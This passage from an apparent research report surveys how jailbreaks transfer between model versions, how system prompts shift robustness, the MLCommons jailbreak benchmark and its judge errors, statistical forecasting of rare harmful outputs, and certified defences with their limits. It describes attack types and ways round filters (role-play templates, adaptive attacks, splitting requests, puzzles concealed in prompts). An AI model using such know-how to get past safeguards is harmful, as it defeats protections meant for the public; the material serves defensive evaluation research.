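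The ranking of templates changed too. The best template on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs after repeated post-training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. A random pick would be right about 1% of the time. The 27% figure makes the change look larger than it was, because the top templates can be almost tied and the team tested each one on only 5 to 24 prompts. Clear leads are more informative. When one template was 10 to 20 percentage points ahead of another, the order reversed in 2.2% of cases after repeated post-training and 25.3% after a new pretraining run. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of cases after a new pretraining run.

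These results help an attacker with a collection of old jailbreaks more than a developer who relies on old tests. The attacker can try the whole collection and needs only one prompt to work, while the developer needs to know that the new model has no serious weakness that the old one lacked. Such a weakness could easily exist even with a correlation of 0.8.

Reusing the same seed did not recreate the same weaknesses. The team repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, starting values and data order. Models from the three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. Small, uncontrolled differences in the graphics chips' calculations were enough to make the runs diverge. A developer who wants to preserve a base model's tested behaviour has to keep the model itself, because repeating the training does not reliably reproduce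 that behaviour.

### Updated models and newly pretrained models

A developer can update a model by keeping the base model and repeating only the post-training. The correlation of 0.984 comes from repeating the post-training with identical data, whereas a real update changes the data, often specifically to fix safety problems. The correlation therefore doesn't show that old jailbreak tests would still be valid after an update.

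Chang and colleagues tested one such change. They replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the first stage of post-training with the same number from other public sources. They left the other 755,338 examples and the second stage unchanged. The table gives the results for their main data mixture.

| What differed | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of post-training | 0.985 |
| Pretraining run | 0.814 |
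| Safety data | 0.558 |
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.470 |

Changing the safety data had a larger effect on which jailbreak prompts worked than changing the pretraining run did. The team had predicted the opposite, and they limited their main conclusion to models with the same post-training. The comparison used only three base models and one alternative set of safety data, but smaller tests on two other mixtures gave similar correlations of 0.553 and 0.578.

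Nearly all of the drop came from 2,000 prompts in a dataset called WildJailbreak, on which models with the same base but different safety data had a correlation of only 0.390. On the 1,212 template prompts, the correlation was 0.821. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak and the replacement did not, which probably explains the difference. The share of responses that the judge counted as non-refusals also fell, from 49% before the switch to 25% after it, although the team had expected the models to become more vulnerable.

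For an updated model, old test results are therefore most useful for kinds of attack that the new training data doesn't affect. A developer who knows what changed in the data can retest the affected kinds first. Real updates may also change a model less than this experiment did, because a developer can add to the old safety data instead of replacing it.

A newly pretrained model needs a new search for jailbreaks. The 0.811 figure is probably too optimistic for this case, because a developer who pretrains again will rarely keep the post-training exactly the same. Even 0.470 may be optimistic, since the models used to measure it had the same size, design and pretraining data, and most of the same post-training. Old jailbreaks are still a good first test, because many will work on the new model.

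For the same reason, if attacks fail against the refusal training of a stand-in model from a different pretraining run, that is weak evidence about the release candidate's refusal training.

### How far the results extend

The jailbreaks worked far more often on the models in the experiment than on current commercial ones. WildGuard classified 52.8% of responses to the jailbreak prompts as non-refusals, but the team checked a sample by hand and lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Errors this frequent could also have distorted the correlations. Two models with the same base often write nearly identical replies, so WildGuard might misclassify both in the same way, making the models look more alike than they are.

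To test for this, two of the authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. The correlation was higher for models that differed only in post-training order than for models from different runs, by 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same responses. The gap therefore did not come from the judge, but the human figure has a wide 95% interval, from 0.036 to 0.294.

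Model size is a bigger uncertainty. The gap was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for 1 billion. The team had predicted that it would shrink steadily as models grew, and these figures neither confirm that nor rule it out for much larger models. Repeating the experiment at scale would take a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an A100 chip.

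The models also had no separate classifiers, and every prompt was static, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could adapt a failed jailbreak to a new model. A better experiment for release decisions would give skilled attackers equal time on models from two pretraining runs and measure how much their work on one helped with the other.

### Why models share jailbreaks

Part of the explanation is how a model represents a prompt internally. Earlier research found that the further a prompt's activations lie along a particular direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. Chang and colleagues measured each prompt's position along this direction in one model and imposed it on a model from another pretraining run. The edited model's agreement with the first rose about half of the way from the usual level for models from different runs to the level for models with the same base.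 When the team assigned the positions to the wrong prompts, agreement fell well below its starting level.

This is causal evidence that much of the difference between runs comes from how strongly each model's refusal signal responds to a particular prompt. The test covered 12 pairings of models with one data mixture, and about half of the difference remains unexplained. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) also found in *One Leak Away* that models inherit jailbreak weaknesses from their own base model more than from unrelated ones.

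Models built on different base models can share weaknesses. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models from three families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and tried each of the resulting 10,329 prompts on every model.

They measured the models' similarity on 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the result. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the most similar activations in each model. The similarity of two models is the number of prompts their lists share, divided by the number of different prompts in the two lists combined. If two lists of 100 share 50 prompts, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

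In 380 source–target pairs of models, the team tested how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. Predictions were never poor when the two models were very similar, but ranged from good to poor when they were less similar. If a new model is very similar to an earlier one, the earlier model's jailbreaks are therefore likely to work on it, but low similarity doesn't show that they will fail. Similarity and prediction quality were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect the same relationship in larger commercial models.

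Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions only. They did this with three pairs of models. The training raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. In all three, strong jailbreaks of the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated.

The result suggests that some shared weaknesses come from how models represent ordinary language, and that changing only the refusal training may not remove them. Angell and colleagues therefore recommend external classifiers, which developers can improve separately from the main model. The result also helps explain why old jailbreaks often still work after an update. Developers normally want an update to preserve most of the model's abilities, which tends to preserve its internal representations too.

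### Predicting how often a new model breaks

If similar models have similar weaknesses, a developer might be able to estimate a new model's robustness from models that others have already tested. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tried this with 82 models from 24 providers in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They converted the models' answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and used the distances between these lists to map how similar the models were. They could then estimate a new model's attack success rate from the rates of its nearest neighbours.

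The full test had 2,622 prompts. For the predictions, the team used 79 of the models and repeatedly split them at random into 50 to learn from and 29 to predict. They scored how well the method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.25. Combining the map with a direct test of the new model scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50.

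The 0.94 came mostly from the direct test, which had 84% of the weight in the combined estimate at 50 prompts. The map helped most when the team could send only a few prompts. With five prompts, the team's best method had an average error of about 11 percentage points. That is accurate enough to identify models that need attention, but far too imprecise to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

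The method also predicts only how often jailbreaks succeed on a model, not which prompts succeed. Two models could be close together on the map and have the same success rate, yet need different fixes. Because the study split the models at random, the method could learn from models of the same age and family as those it predicted. A developer with a new generation of models would have no such models to use, and the study did not test how well older models predict newer ones.

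Helm and colleagues found that similar behaviour can be a better guide than a shared provider to whether a defence that works on one model will work on another. They chose a defence that worked well on one model, an example of a refused request placed before each prompt, and tried it on others. On 30 target models, a defence from the model most similar in behaviour reduced attack success by 32.7 percentage points on average, compared with 28.6 for one from another model by the same provider. A company's own previous model may therefore not be the best comparison for its new one. The defence also reduced the share of harmless requests answered by the models it was chosen for, from 73% to 41%.

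### One model under different instructions

Robustness can also change when the model stays the same. Helm and colleagues ran one small Google model with 100 system prompts, the instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation begins. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%.

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in seven open models. They used three existing attack methods to prepare jailbreaks against each model while it had no special instructions. They then sent the same jailbreaks to that model with each of five system prompts that described a personality, such as being outgoing or conscientious. None of these prompts mentioned safety, and harmful requests without a jailbreak always failed.

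Under one attack, the success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58% when the instructions described a conscientious personality. Under another, the rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. The main tests used 50 harmful requests, so each change involved more than 25 requests, too many for a few borderline cases to explain.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the model easier to jailbreak than the default did. This is about what we would expect if the default were no different from the rest, so it is not good evidence that the default is unusually safe. With six sets of instructions and no ties, one of the other five would have the highest attack success rate in five-sixths of combinations, or 17.5 out of 21. The size of the changes in success rate is a better reason for concern than the number of combinations in which they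 occurred.

No personality was consistently safe or dangerous. The conscientious personality raised the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B by 56 percentage points under one attack, by 4 under another and not at all under the third. Prompts describing ordinary jobs also had large effects. On a model with a default attack success rate of 14%, 15 role prompts that people had shared online changed the rate by between −10 and +50 points, with the largest increase for a philosophy tutor. Testers therefore can't rely on one worst-case set of instructions for every model and attack.

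These shifts were also linked to refusal-related activations. Park and colleagues found a direction in one model's activations that separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Across the six sets of instructions, the average position along this direction had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rate. For the role prompts, the correlation fell to 0.61. Unlike Chang and colleagues, they did not change the activations, so their result does not establish a cause.

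Park and colleagues' comparison of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B shows how testing with only default instructions can mislead a developer about a new version. With those instructions, one attack succeeded 88% of the time against the older model and 90% against the newer one, so robustness seemed unchanged. With the five personalities, however, the attack's success rate ranged from 72% to 84% for the older model and from 38% to 86% for the newer one. They propose reporting this spread alongside the usual success rate.

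A developer can test its own chat product with the exact instructions it will use. But businesses that build on the model often write their own instructions after release, so pre-release tests can cover only a sample of them.

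## The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and the limits of fixed tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed method of scoring the answers. Unlike a public bounty, a developer can run it privately on an unreleased model and repeat it on every later version. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities, released version 1.0 of a jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Across eight models, known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. MLCommons also measured the error rate of its automated judge, which was high enough to limit how much a developer can rely on a good score when deciding whether to release a model.

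### How the benchmark works

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe a paired test. Each model first receives 264 harmful requests in plain form, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and weapons that kill indiscriminately. It then receives the same requests disguised by jailbreaks. The resilience gap is the difference between the two results:

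resilience gap = safe-answer rate without attack − safe-answer rate under attack.

If a model answers safely 80% of the time without attacks and 60% of the time under attack, its gap is 20 percentage points. The gap measures how much attacks lower the rate of safe answers, so a less safe model can have a smaller gap. A model that falls from 98% to 88% has a gap of 10 points, while one that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of 5, even though it gives unsafe answers to 35% of the attacks.

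MLCommons therefore bases its grades on the unsafe-answer rate under attack, but most grades are relative to the rate of a reference model, a fairly small open model. "Good" means between half and one and a half times that rate. If the reference model gave unsafe answers to 20% of attacks, a model that did so for 29% would still be "Good". Only the top grade has an absolute threshold, which is 0.1%.

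To choose the requests, the team ran about 12,000 public practice prompts on 12 models. They kept prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, ranked them by how many models had answered safely, and had two reviewers pick from the top 75 in each category. This leaves the attacks some resistance to overcome, but it also means the scores don't describe harmful requests in general.

The attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Each is a single message, and MLCommons keeps the exact set secret. The team tuned the attacks on three models and kept the settings that worked best. One of the three, a small Qwen model, was also among the eight models in the final test, which may have made its gap look larger. The team implemented 12 attacks but reports results for 11, because the judge had a problem with the other one.

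The judge is a group of language models that scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales: how acceptable the answer makes the harmful act seem, and how much it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it still fails.

### What changed between versions

*Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced the paired test and the resilience gap. Version 0.7 (MLCommons, February 2026) classified jailbreaks by how they work, with rules that assign each one to a single mechanism, so that developers can state which kinds of attack a benchmark covers. It contained no test results. Version 1.0 includes at least one attack from each of the eight categories in this classification, but does not cover every mechanism within them.

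| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Text models tested | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Plain requests | 1,200 | 264 |
| Judge | One model | Several models |
| Unsafe answers the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe answers the judge wrongly flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Average resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |

MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and judge for version 1.0, so the smaller gap in that version is not evidence that models improved. For its main safety benchmark, MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between results from the same version and language. To track a trend, a developer has to run the same version of the benchmark on all its models, including the old ones.

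### Results of version 1.0

The average hides a large difference between small and large models. The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the five large models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

Maple and colleagues do not know why. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests. The judge may also have failed to understand some of the answers. Only the first explanation would be a sign of robustness, and even then the models might not recognise an unfamiliar jailbreak.

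The attacks had the largest effect in the categories where models were safest without them. The share of unsafe answers rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crime and from 3.7% to 17.9% for weapons. The figures without attacks come from very small samples. Each category had 192 answers, from 24 requests to each of eight models, so 1.6% is three unsafe answers and 3.7% is seven.

Role-play and ready-made templates were the most effective kind of attack, with an average success rate of 35.7%. Attacks that asked for the answer in a structured format succeeded 32.8% of the time. Encodings, small changes to the text and direct orders to ignore the rules succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time. Encoded requests may have failed partly because some models could not decode them. A more capable successor might understand and answer them, so a low success rate on an older model is a poor reason to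 skip those attacks on a new one.

### What its authors say it is for

Goel and colleagues suggest that developers set a maximum acceptable gap for each category before release, and repeat the test whenever they update the model or new kinds of attack appear. A limit on the gap alone would be weak, because a model could meet it by answering plain requests badly. Goel and colleagues also say that the grades are not "an assessment of risk", because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

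When MLCommons released version 0.5, it described its judge's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". The version 1.0 judge missed about as many unsafe answers and wrongly flagged more safe ones, so the warning still seems to apply. Maple and colleagues consider the new judge stable enough to grade models relative to one another, but not to give precise rates of unsafe answers. They do not publish each model's results by category because they cannot yet give reliable margins of error for them. Deciding whether a model's safeguards against weapons requests are good enough would depend on its results for that category.

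The benchmark also leaves out long conversations and models that use tools. These omissions matter for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, whose developers worried most about cyberattacks that take many steps.

### Training against known attacks

A developer who knows what a benchmark contains can train a model to pass it. This can also happen by accident, because test prompts that appear online can end up in the next model's training data. Version 1.0 is partly exposed to this problem. Its jailbreaks are secret, but the techniques are public, and the plain requests come from MLCommons' public practice set.

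Training a model against public jailbreaks protects users from people who copy those jailbreaks, but it may not protect them from new ones. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that had been trained on examples of attacks. Against one, a fixed set of planted instructions succeeded 2% of the time, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 96% of the time. An adaptive attack on another defence, designed to stop jailbreaks, succeeded every time.

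Keeping the prompts secret makes it harder to train for the test, but it also makes unreleased models harder to test. MLCommons limited version 1.0 to models with downloadable weights, partly so that it could control who kept the prompts. Testing an unreleased commercial model requires giving the developer the prompts or giving MLCommons the model. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a compromise MLCommons uses for its main safety benchmark, in which developers can use a public practice set in-house, while the official test uses hidden prompts and reveals only the final grades.

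A benchmark can also include checks for this kind of training. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security risks, has both public and private prompts, so a model that does much better on the public ones was probably trained on them or on something similar. It also pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one to detect excessive refusals. MLCommons could likewise put harmless requests inside its jailbreaks. A model that refused those too would be reacting to the jailbreak format rather than to the danger of the request.

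### Static and adaptive attacks

The MLCommons benchmark tests every model with attacks prepared in advance. Some of the techniques improve a prompt over many attempts, but on a different model. The benchmark then measures whether the finished prompt also works on the model being tested. As with 0DIN's catalogue of old jailbreaks, this tends to make a new model look more robust than it is.

Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences they tested, also compared several automated methods with a contest of more than 500 people. On a selected set of tasks, static attacks never succeeded, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded on every task.

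Some of these attackers had advantages that the public would lack. For example, when attacking separate filters, the automated search had access to the filter's confidence scores. The results are therefore stronger evidence that static tests miss weaknesses than of how often a real attacker would succeed.

The technology company Cisco found a similar problem when it compared commercial models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports attack success rates for single messages and for longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose about ninefold, to nearly 25%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate for single messages but the lowest of all 15 models, about 8%, in longer conversations. A developer therefore can't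 estimate how a model will fare against a persistent attacker by multiplying its static score by a standard factor, and even the ranking of models may change.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a judge misses a share m of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. If the true share of unsafe answers is t, the judge will report

t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f.

MLCommons measured m as 16.4% and f as 37.9% on human-labelled answers. With those values, even a perfectly safe model would have a reported rate of 37.9%. But the reported rates were only 11.1% without attacks and 18.7% under attack, so the judge must have flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the full test than among the labelled answers. The labelled answers may have been unusually hard to judge, while the full test probably contained many plain refusals.

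The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the results. If the judge still missed 16.4% of unsafe answers, a reported rate of 18.7% would mean a true rate of about 17% if the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, but only about 5% if it wrongly flagged 15%.

The resilience gap avoids this problem only if the judge is equally accurate in both halves of the test. That is unlikely, because jailbreaks often produce strange answers that are harder to judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers to plain requests and 13% of safe answers under attack, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would appear to have a gap of 8 points, slightly more than the average gap in version 1.0.

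Missed jailbreaks are more dangerous for a release decision, because they make a model look safer than it is. The judge's average miss rate may also hide a much higher rate on a particular attack. Two of the attacks were missing from the labelled set, so the judge's accuracy on them is unknown. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, but only one person labelled the remaining 819. Franco's five judge models also gave widely different verdicts, so adding more judges does not by itself settle what counts as a jailbreak.

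Judge errors matter most for well-protected models. Suppose a model gives 20 unsafe answers out of 10,000, and its successor gives 40. A judge that misses 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would report about 117 for the old model and 133 for the new one. The reported number rises by only 14% even though real failures doubled, and a rise that small could easily be chance. A developer could solve much of this problem by having people read the flagged answers, since there are so few. They would also need to read a sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many unsafe answers the judge had missed.

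### Why benchmarks are still useful

Benchmarks are most useful for showing when a new version of a model has become worse. Bounties usually reward universal jailbreaks in a few dangerous areas, so participants have little reason to check whether a model has become easier to persuade to help with fraud. The MLCommons test combines 264 requests with 11 attacks, which gives about 2,900 prompts per model. Franco found that persuasion attacks succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1. At those rates, the test would record about 12 successes on the old model and 222 on the new one. Even an imperfect judge would probably reveal a change that large.

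Benchmarks also make it harder to explain away a bad result. If a bounty finds more jailbreaks in a new model than in the old one, the model may be weaker, or the participants may have been better. A benchmark removes the second explanation by using the same attacks on both models. But developers can still choose which benchmarks to publicise, and Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that the benchmarks developers highlight often serve as "flexible narrative devices". Scores are comparable only when developers report the same test, even if the result is unflattering.

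A poor score on the benchmark is more conclusive than a good one, as with any collection of old jailbreaks. BIML (2026), a research institute for machine-learning security, recommends using benchmarks to compare models on specific tasks but never as security ratings.

A test can be repeatable and still generate new attacks if it fixes the search method instead of the prompts. FAR.AI's leaderboard does part of this by using the same procedure on every model to search for combinations of known techniques that work. A developer could go further by running the same automated attacker with the same budget on each version of a model and letting it adapt to every refusal. The attacker would eventually become outdated, and the developer would then need to run both the old and new attackers on at least one model to keep the results comparable.

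### What an earlier score adds

If a developer can rerun the benchmark on a new model, the old model's score adds almost nothing to the estimate of the new model's score. MLCommons treats a system as a new one to test after any change, including a change to its standing instructions.

Suppose a new model gives unsafe answers to 2% of 2,900 attacked prompts, and scores typically change by about 3 percentage points from one version to the next. If the prompts were independent, the standard error of the new score would be about 0.26 points. The best combined estimate weights each score by how precisely it predicts the new model's true rate, so the previous version's score would get less than 1% of the weight. The prompts are not independent, because they share requests and attacks. But even if this made the standard error four times as large, the previous version's score would get only about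 a tenth of the weight.

The developer still needs the old score to detect a decline. It can also help the developer interpret the new score, because the developer knows what happened to the old model after release. If the old model gave unsafe answers to 1% of the benchmark's attacks and the public found a universal jailbreak within a week, a score of 1% on the new model is no reason to expect its safeguards to last longer. With the scores and post-release histories of many models, researchers could test whether benchmark scores predict how long safeguards last after release. Maple and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the benchmark gives developers no evidence of how much protection a pass mark represents.

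## Statistical forecasts and mathematical proofs of robustness

A benchmark score covers only the prompts in the benchmark, but a release decision has to account for the far larger number that the public will send. Some researchers use statistics to forecast the worst result at deployment scale from a small sample. Others look for mathematical proofs that a defence stops every attack of some kind, or that no such defence can exist. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful as long as attackers use only the methods in the sample. The proofs don't depend on what attackers try, but they cover either small changes to a prompt or models deliberately built to be unusual.

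### Measuring near misses

The rule of three uses only the number of failed attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each failure by measuring how close it came to succeeding. A model may refuse the same prompt 99 times and answer it on the hundredth, so each prompt has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful answer. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 100 is much more dangerous than one with 1 in a billion, but a tester who tries each prompt once will probably record both as failures.

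These probabilities matter because attackers can repeat themselves. Suppose every prompt has a 1% chance of breaking model A, while on model B one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do. Trying each prompt once gives an attack success rate of about 1% on both models. After 100 tries per prompt, 63% of prompts have broken model A, but still only 1% have broken model B. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula. If P is the chance that a prompt gets a safe answer, the share of prompts that succeed at least once in k tries is

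1 − E[Pᵏ],

where E means the average over all prompts.

### From 1,000 queries to 100,000

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If s(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

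ln(1/n) = a·s(n) + b, so s(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The team estimates a and b from the ten highest scores in the sample, extends the line to a larger n, and converts the resulting score back into a probability.

In a hypothetical example, a developer measures 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore halves the exponent, from −8 to −4. Under the formula, with a about −3.3 and b about −14.3, every further tenfold increase in queries halves it again.

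| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 3 |

If the developer had sent each of the 1,000 queries once, the model would almost certainly have refused them all. But according to the forecast, 100,000 queries of the same kind would probably produce a serious jailbreak.

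The forecast is sensitive to a few measurements. If the figure for one query in 1,000 had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 10. The formula also can never show that a model is safe, because the worst query's probability keeps rising towards 100% as the number of queries grows. It is useful for estimating the number of queries at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

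Many queries that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer can also add up to a large risk. If 100,000 people each send a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one person gets such an answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk separately.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The team tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries on each. In most tests, the team calculated the probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. It then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

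The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The share rose to 86% for forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, was less accurate. It also underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the main method.

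The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, much more than one would expect from the 72% figure. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. The average error was less than 2 percentage points, so most of the large misses probably involved tiny probabilities.

In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by about 17 percentage points on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. A reply can contain the key term without being useful to a criminal, so even this test measured harm only approximately.

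Detecting a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 requires sampling at least 10,000 replies to a query, or ten million for a set of 1,000 queries. Calculating the probability of one specific answer avoids this sampling, but it does not account for any separate classifier that would block the answer, so the forecast would not cover the full release candidate.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a way to estimate each query's risk with less compute. The paper tests forecasts on 7,725 queries, made by paraphrasing 309 harmful requests 25 times each, and uses 30% of the queries to forecast the risk from the other 70%. The second group is only about 2.3 times as large as the first, so this is a much easier test than using 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000.

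Another follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), describes training AI agents so that their worst behaviour is easier to forecast. During training, the researchers randomly split each set of tasks into a small group for making the forecast and a large one that simulates deployment. Better forecasts would help with release decisions even if the agents failed just as often. But a random split gives both groups the same kinds of task, and real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the kinds used for the forecast.

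### When attackers invent something new

All these forecasts assume that the sample and the later queries come from the same population. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model, and they did not test how accurate their forecasts would be if that happened.

Suppose one query in a million uses a technique that the developer has never seen, and the technique works half the time. A sample of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of including it. The other queries' scores contain no information about the technique, so they may still fall on a perfectly straight line and produce a reassuring forecast. Over ten million queries, people would use the technique about ten times and succeed about five times, and they would use it much more often once someone published it.

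The error could be very large. Nasr and colleagues used a different kind of attack to break defences that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. Extrapolating from the fixed set would have predicted only further successes by attacks of the same kind.

A developer can reduce this problem by repeating the forecast after release with real queries. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability and estimating how much longer the model can stay in use at low risk. This would catch a technique that gradually improves over many attempts, but it would be less useful against someone who develops a jailbreak on another model and succeeds with it on the first try.

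### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every input within some distance of a given one, including inputs nobody has tried. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), SmoothLLM (2023) provided the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. This works well against attacks that add machine-generated gibberish to a request, because the gibberish often fails when a few characters change.

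Suppose SmoothLLM makes 11 altered copies of a prompt, and each has a 20% chance of jailbreaking the model. The chance that a majority succeed is about 1.2%. But if the attack is a persuasive story that still makes sense with a few typing errors, each copy might succeed 60% of the time. A majority would then succeed about 75% of the time, so the vote would help the attacker.

SmoothLLM's proof assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* reports that success rates fall gradually instead, and replaces the assumption with a measured probability of failure. This makes the guarantee more realistic but weaker. The probability comes from known attacks, so the guarantee extends to a new attack only if changing characters disrupts that attack as easily.

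In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption by counting how many parts of the prompt an attacker changes. Their system creates many shortened versions of the user's text by removing random parts, runs the model on each, and combines the results. They also train the model to handle text with missing parts.

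A simple case shows where such a guarantee ends. Suppose a harmful request has N = 100 words, each shortened version keeps k = 10 of them, and the model refuses 95% of the versions. If an attacker replaces r words, the share of versions that contain none of the replacements is

C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from N. With five replacements, 58% of versions are unaffected, so at most 42% can switch from refusal to compliance. At least 53% of all versions still lead to a refusal, whichever words the attacker picks. With six replacements, the guaranteed share drops to 47% and the certificate no longer applies.

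Cheng and colleagues report that their defence reduced the success rate of one family of automated attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. The defence kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that alter characters. The certificate does not guarantee the 1.2% rate, which comes from tests on known attacks.

The certificate also covers only requests that the model already refuses. Rewriting the whole request, or splitting it into harmless-looking parts, takes it outside the certified distance. Increasing that distance would create a different problem, because a small change in wording can completely change what a request means. For example, a system that provably gives the same verdict after any one-word change could not allow recipes for mustard and block recipes for mustard gas.

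*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory with an analysis that applies to smoothing defences in general. It also presents a defence that works on commercial models without access to their internals, and reports good results against adaptive attacks. But a guarantee for this family of defences still depends on how the model responds to altered prompts.

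*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited six defences that check or alter prompts, using six open models and attacks that change a request's meaning or framing. The audit produced 13,800 records. For each defence, the researchers examined which design assumption had failed and how much of the protection came from the model's own refusals. Among attacks arriving by the same route, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. A developer that credits a certified filter with the full system's results may therefore lose much of the protection when it changes the model behind the filter.

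### A proof that some filters cannot work

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no fast external filter can block all harmful prompts without also blocking harmless ones.

Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Solving the original 1996 version requires repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but without them there is no known way to avoid doing the squarings one after another.

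In the proof, a hypothetical model finds a puzzle concealed in an ordinary-looking prompt, solves it and follows the instruction inside. The puzzle looks like the random variation found in any normal text. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell these prompts from harmless ones.

The other theorems cover different kinds of filter:

| Theorem | Filters that fail | Cryptographic assumption | Special condition |
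|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | The model solves concealed puzzles |
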